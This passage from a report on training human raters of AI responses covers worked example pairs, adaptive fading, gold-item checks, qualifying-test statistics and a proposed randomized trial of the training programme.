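The closest test on preference labels, a small study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, used the same general order, with an example first and then practice with feedback. The training's effects didn't fully carry over to a different game, so raters should train on the kind of material they will judge.

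Worked pairs come early in the programme because expert solutions helped crowd workers with web searches. The six pairs should cover different types of case, such as a false claim, an ignored instruction, a stranger's private details, a padded long response, a long response whose length is justified, and two sound responses that differ only in tone.

Unaided practice gets more time than the worked pairs because the accuracy gains of McCusker and Hauenstein's raters came from practice and feedback. The explained errors are the easiest stage to cut because their average benefit in experiments was small. The qualifying test comes a day later because scores straight after a lesson can overstate the benefit of a method whose effects fade.

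### One pair in three forms

Raters who compare responses can easily decide too early. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a fixed reading order meant to stop 16 annotators from choosing between long research reports after skimming the first few paragraphs. The annotators first noted what the user had asked for, then read each report in full without comparing them. Next, they compared the two on four criteria, and only then chose one and wrote down the main reason.

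Short responses need a simpler version, such as the four steps used earlier to explain fading. Suppose a user asks, "My cookie recipe says 350°F. What should I set my Celsius oven to?" The guidelines rank accuracy first, then following instructions, then tone, as they did for the Moon pair.

| Response A | Response B |
|---|---|
| "Good news, this one's easy! Halve the Fahrenheit figure and add 25, which gives you a toasty 200°C. Turn the tray halfway through for an even, golden bake." | "Subtract 32 and multiply by 5/9. That is about 177°C, so set it to 175 or 180." |

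As a worked pair, this comes with all four steps filled in:

1. The responses give different temperatures. A is also friendlier and adds a tip about turning the tray.
2. (350 − 32) × 5/9 = 177, so B is right. A's 200°C is 392°F, which could easily burn the cookies.
3. Accuracy decides the pair, because the user asked for one number and A gets it wrong. The tip is sensible but doesn't make up for that.
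4. B is better.

As a completion task, it comes with the first two steps, and the trainee does the others:

1. The responses give different temperatures. A is also friendlier and adds a tip about turning the tray.
2. (350 − 32) × 5/9 = 177, so B is right and A is wrong.
3. Which criterion decides this pair: accuracy, following instructions or tone? Why?
4. Which response is better?

The trainee then sees the trusted judge's reason and compares it with their own.

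As an unaided item, the pair comes with nothing but the guidelines. The trainee gives a verdict and a reason, and the feedback depends on both:

| Trainee's answer | Feedback |
|---|---|
| B, because A's temperature is wrong | Correct. 350°F is about 177°C. |
| B, because it is shorter | Right verdict, but length doesn't decide this pair. If A had given 177°C and the right method, A would have won on tone. |
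| A, because it is friendlier and adds a tip | A does have the better tone, but its temperature is wrong. Do the conversion before you choose. |

The second row matters most because it corrects a trainee who gives the right answer for the wrong reason. A real course would use a different pair in each form so that trainees couldn't rely on remembering that the answer was B.

### When to remove or restore a step

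Most experiments on fading removed the worked steps on a fixed schedule, whether or not the learner was keeping up. Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling (2006) compared a fixed schedule with an adaptive one among 65 high-school students learning to analyse electrical circuits. In the adaptive version, students who solved every blank step got one more blank step in the next problem. When they got a step wrong, the next problem showed them how to do that step.

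The adaptive group averaged 95 on problems like those they had practised, compared with 87 for the fixed group, and practised for about two minutes less. On problems with a different structure, the adaptive group's average was still very low, at 20, compared with 7 for the fixed group. Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010), in *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*, also found that adaptive fading led to better learning than fixed fading in both a laboratory and a classroom experiment.

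Raters need a slightly stricter rule, because the circuit students had to type in an answer while raters choose from a short list. Someone who guesses among three criteria is right a third of the time, but right twice in a row only a ninth of the time. So the programme uses this rule:

1. After two pairs in a row with every blank step right, leave one more step blank.
2. After a mistake on a step, show that step worked on the next pair, then leave it blank again.
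3. After three mistakes on the same step, have a trainer talk to the trainee.

The criterion and the verdict count as one step, since the verdict usually follows from the criterion. That step is left blank first, then the fact-check, then the search for differences. The third part of the rule is for trainees who understand the guidelines but disagree with them.

The diagnostic test sets the starting point. Suppose a beginner gets 11 of the 20 subject questions right and 9 of the 20 guideline questions, while a physician who will compare medical responses gets 19 and 10. The physician doesn't need anyone to check the medical facts, so that step is blank from the start, but both need help with the criteria. Their completion tasks might go like this:

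| Pair | Beginner | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criterion and verdict: right | Fact-check right, criterion wrong |
| 2 | Criterion and verdict: right | Criterion and verdict shown; fact-check right |
| 3 | Fact-check added: misses a false claim | Fact-check, criterion and verdict: right |
| 4 | Fact-check shown; criterion and verdict right | Fact-check, criterion and verdict: right |
| 5 | Fact-check blank again: all right | All steps: right |
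| 6 | All right | All steps: right; moves on |
| 7 | All steps: right | |
| 8 | All steps: right; moves on | |

On the first pair, both responses were true and the user had asked for plain words, but the physician chose the more technical one.

Twenty questions give only a rough idea of what someone knows. That is acceptable for choosing where a trainee starts, because the rule corrects a wrong starting point after a few minutes. It would be less acceptable for the qualifying test, where a wrong result can lose someone a job.

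### How long the qualifying test should be

A test score is an estimate of a rater's accuracy, and short tests give poor estimates. For a rater who is right 80% of the time, the standard error on 20 gold items is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 20) = 0.089

or about 9 percentage points. Around 40% of such raters would score 70% or lower, or 90% or higher, purely by luck. This table shows what happens with a pass mark of 75%:

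| Gold items | Standard error for an 80% accurate rater | 80% accurate raters who fail | 65% accurate raters who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 points | 20% | 25% |
| 40 | 6.3 points | 16% | 12% |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 9% | 2% |

Lengthening the test from 20 items to 40 halves the number of weak raters who pass, but does little to help good raters whose accuracy is only slightly above the pass mark. A company could therefore give everyone 40 items, give another 40 to those who get between 28 and 31 right, and score that group on all 80. This is better than replacing the first score with the second, because replacement makes it easier to pass by luck.

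Real tests can do better than these figures suggest, because many raters are well above or below the pass mark. Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, had 45 raters score 75 essays with known scores and then another 100. Tests of only ten essays classified raters correctly 87% of the time, judged by the full set of 75, so about six of the 45 raters would still get the wrong result. Adding a rule that failed anyone who made a large error made the short tests much less accurate.

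### Hidden gold items and gaps

Raters can get worse after they pass, so the programme keeps testing them during the work. If one pair in 20 is a gold pair, a rater who judges 200 pairs a day sees ten gold pairs a day and 50 in a five-day week. For a rater who is 80% accurate, the standard error is about 13 percentage points on a day's score and 6 on a week's, so a supervisor who reacts to one bad day will mostly be reacting to chance.

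The right number of gold items depends on their purpose. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out how many to use when the aim is to correct each worker's bias before averaging everyone's answers. In their simplest model, the expected squared error is

(σ² / r) × (1 + 1/k)

where σ² is the random variation in workers' answers, r is the number of workers per ordinary item, and k is the number of gold items each worker answers. Going from one gold item to ten cuts the second part from 2 to 1.1, but going from 10 to 100 only cuts it to 1.01, and every gold item takes the place of an ordinary one. The best k turns out to be close to the square root of the total number of items a worker answers.

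That means about 20 gold items for a worker who answers 400 items, or one in 20, and about 100 for a worker who answers 10,000, or one in 100. But Liu and colleagues derived the rule for numerical estimates such as prices, and assumed that a worker's bias stays the same, so a company that wants to notice when a rater's standard changes shouldn't reduce gold items this far.

The gold items need checking too. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), a guide from ETS, describes a testing programme that reviews any gold response on which fewer than 60% of raters give the official score. An expert then decides whether the score is wrong or the response is borderline. A borderline response may become a training example with an explanation. Raters who guess on a preference pair will be right about 50% of the time, so a company that compares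 responses might set the limit higher, at 70%.

Raters who have been away for a week or more get ten gold pairs with immediate feedback. Studies by Finn and colleagues and by Wendler and colleagues support recalibrating after a gap but don't give an exact cut-off, so a week is a guess. The ten pairs are meant as a reminder and are too few to use in deciding whether someone should keep the job.

### How testing bodies do it

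Testing bodies put more work into preparation and supervision. Scorers of Florida's state writing test train for three days before they take a qualifying test, according to *Report on the Scoring of the FCAT Writing Assessment*. The US National Center for Education Statistics, which runs a national assessment of school students called NAEP, supplies 200 sample responses for each question. Specialists choose the examples, practice sets and qualifying sets from these responses. An AI company can't collect 200 responses to every question a user might ask, so it has to choose its examples by type of case.

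NAEP's qualifying test is shorter than the one proposed here. According to NCES's *Qualifying Sets* (2008), scorers of the more complex questions judge two sets of 10 to 12 papers. They must match the official score exactly on 90% of papers when the scale has two levels, 80% when it has three, and 70% when it has four to six. On a 20-paper test with a 90% pass mark, a scorer who matches the official score on 90% of papers in the long run would fail about a third of the time. NAEP trainers can put a scorer who fails on probation, with closer checks, instead of removing them. AI companies could do the same, because a short test often fails capable raters.

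The biggest difference is in how often raters recalibrate. According to NAEP's *Calibration of Scoring Raters* (2007), teams generally scored a calibration set after any break longer than 15 minutes, including lunch. McClellan (2010), in *Constructed-Response Scoring*, says that ETS raters recalibrated at the start of every shift, and that anyone who failed twice could not score that shift. The later result from Wendler and colleagues suggests that most raters can recalibrate less often. But frequent calibration may suit a new rubric that supervisors are still revising.

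Supervisors at testing bodies also reread some ordinary work. At NAEP, they reread about 5% of each scorer's output. This helps catch errors that hidden gold items can miss, since McClellan points out that those items are clear examples of each score and so don't represent borderline cases. The programme should likewise have a trusted judge review a few of each rater's close calls every week.

This evidence doesn't prove that the testing bodies' methods are the best. McCaffrey and colleagues say that no single threshold suits every test, and some limits in their case studies come from experience with similar tests. But their advice is more thorough than the onboarding in some recent AI projects. The 32 professional annotators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) had a video call or recorded tutorial, then did ten practice items, which the researchers reviewed to check that people understood the workflow.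 In *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which collected and graded explanations, seven annotators studied examples, then did 15 to 40 practice items for each task. Two of the researchers marked the work and returned it for the annotators to learn from. This training is closer to the unaided practice proposed here, although the feedback came after the whole set.

### What changes for rubrics and red-teaming

Raters using a rubric have to judge each line separately, so their steps are to find the relevant passage, decide whether it meets the line, and give the points. Suppose a rubric for the oven question gives two points for a temperature within 5°C of the correct one, one for a correct method, and none for anything else. Response A gets 0 and B gets 3. A trainee who gives A a point for its tip about the tray has let a general impression affect the score, and needs to see that line demonstrated again.

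Rubrics with several score levels also need examples at every level. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend varying the style of the examples within each level and including unusual responses that are hard to score.

A rubric test can contain less information than its number of judgements suggests. Four responses with ten lines each give 40 judgements, but a rater who misreads a response may get several of its lines wrong. If judgements of lines in the same response have a correlation of 0.2, ten lines are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6, independent judgements. The whole test is then equivalent to about 14 independent judgements, so using more responses with fewer lines each is better.

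The programme suits only the half of a red-teamer's job that involves rating. Trainees can learn to judge whether an attack succeeded and how severe the fault is from worked reports, completion tasks and gold items. To teach the search for new faults, a trainer could combine the methods described earlier by giving trainees a harmless target such as the film guide, ten minutes to work alone, and then a different annotated example each.

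The search for weaknesses has no answer key, but a company could make a partial one by planting 20 weaknesses in a practice model. It could then count how many different weaknesses each group of trainees finds, which would show whether a course has taught everyone to search in the same place.

### A trial to test the programme

The most doubtful assumption in the programme is that new raters should study judged pairs before they judge any. A trial could test this by randomly assigning raters to one of three groups:

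| Group | Training |
|---|---|
| Worked examples with fading | Stages 2 to 5 of the programme |
| Practice with feedback | The same pairs, all judged unaided, with the trusted judge's verdict and reason after each |
| Guidelines alone | The written guidelines, with no practice |

The first two groups should spend the same paid time, so that any difference between them comes from the method. The third group will finish sooner, and comparing it with the others shows whether a course is worth its cost. Everyone takes the diagnostic test before a computer assigns them to groups. It assigns new and experienced raters separately so that each group gets a similar mix.

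All three groups judge 50 gold pairs the next day and 50 different ones four weeks later. The researchers should state in advance that the main result is the difference between the first two groups on the later test. Between the tests, everyone does the same ordinary work without feedback on gold items, because feedback might erase the differences between groups. The people who choose the test pairs shouldn't see the course, or they may pick cases that it covers. Some pairs should have the error in the more fluent response and some in the plainer one, since a course could simply teach raters to distrust good writing.

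The trial does not remove raters for low scores. If weak raters had to leave after the first test, the researchers could not tell whether accuracy rose because of the teaching or because those raters had gone. They should also analyse everyone who starts, including those who abandon the course, in the group the computer assigned them to, because uneven dropout made the web-search experiment hard to interpret.

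Paying people separately for the tests should bring most of them back, but some scores will still be missing. Suppose 80 of the 87 people in the first group take the later test and average 75%, while the other group averages 70%. If the seven missing people would have averaged 60%, the first group's true average is 73.8%, and its lead shrinks from 5 points to 3.8. The researchers should report how their result changes under several assumptions about the missing scores.

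The 87 comes from a standard calculation. Suppose practice with feedback leads to 70% accuracy, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75% at the usual 5% significance level. If every judgement were independent, each group would need

(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² = 1,248 judgements

The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.842 to the 80% chance. But 50 judgements from one rater tell the researchers less than one judgement from each of 50 raters, because some raters are better than others. If two judgements by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the number grows by a factor of

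1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

That makes about 4,306 judgements per group. If each rater judges 50 pairs, the trial needs 87 raters per group, or 261 across the three groups. If 15% never take the later test, it should start with about 103 per group, or 309 in all.

The correlation is a guess. In the large study of school tests, differences between raters accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy, which would reduce the number needed to 62 raters per group. But those raters had already passed a test, and new ones probably differ more. With a correlation of 0.10, each group would need 148 raters. At the guessed correlation, doubling the test to 100 pairs would only reduce the number from 87 to 75.

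A trial of this size could answer only one main question. Comparing all three pairs of groups, with a suitably strict significance threshold, would take about 115 people per group. Detecting a rise in accuracy of only two percentage points, which would still mean 2,000 more correct labels in every 100,000, would take about 560 per group. Testing whether worked pairs help beginners more than experienced raters would take about four times as many people as the main comparison, if the difference in benefit were also five percentage points.

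A pilot with 20 or 30 raters would show how long the stages take and whether the gold pairs are too easy. The researchers should publish the pilot's details. Oppenlaender, Abbas and Gadiraju (2023), in *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing*, reviewed 171 articles and found that researchers often left out basic facts about their pilots, such as how many workers took part and what they earned.

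The raters' pay would be a small expense for a large company. Mercor pays its contractors an average of about $133 a day, so a day's work from 309 people would cost roughly $41,000. Writing and checking the gold pairs would probably cost more, but the company needs those anyway. The company could also train a reward model on each group's labels to check whether more accurate labels lead to better rewards.

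The results could simplify the programme. If trainees who practise with feedback do at least as well after four weeks as those who study worked examples, the company can drop stages 2 to 4 and let trainees judge pairs from the start. If trainees given only the guidelines do as well as those on either course, the company should spend the money on better guidelines and a longer qualifying test.
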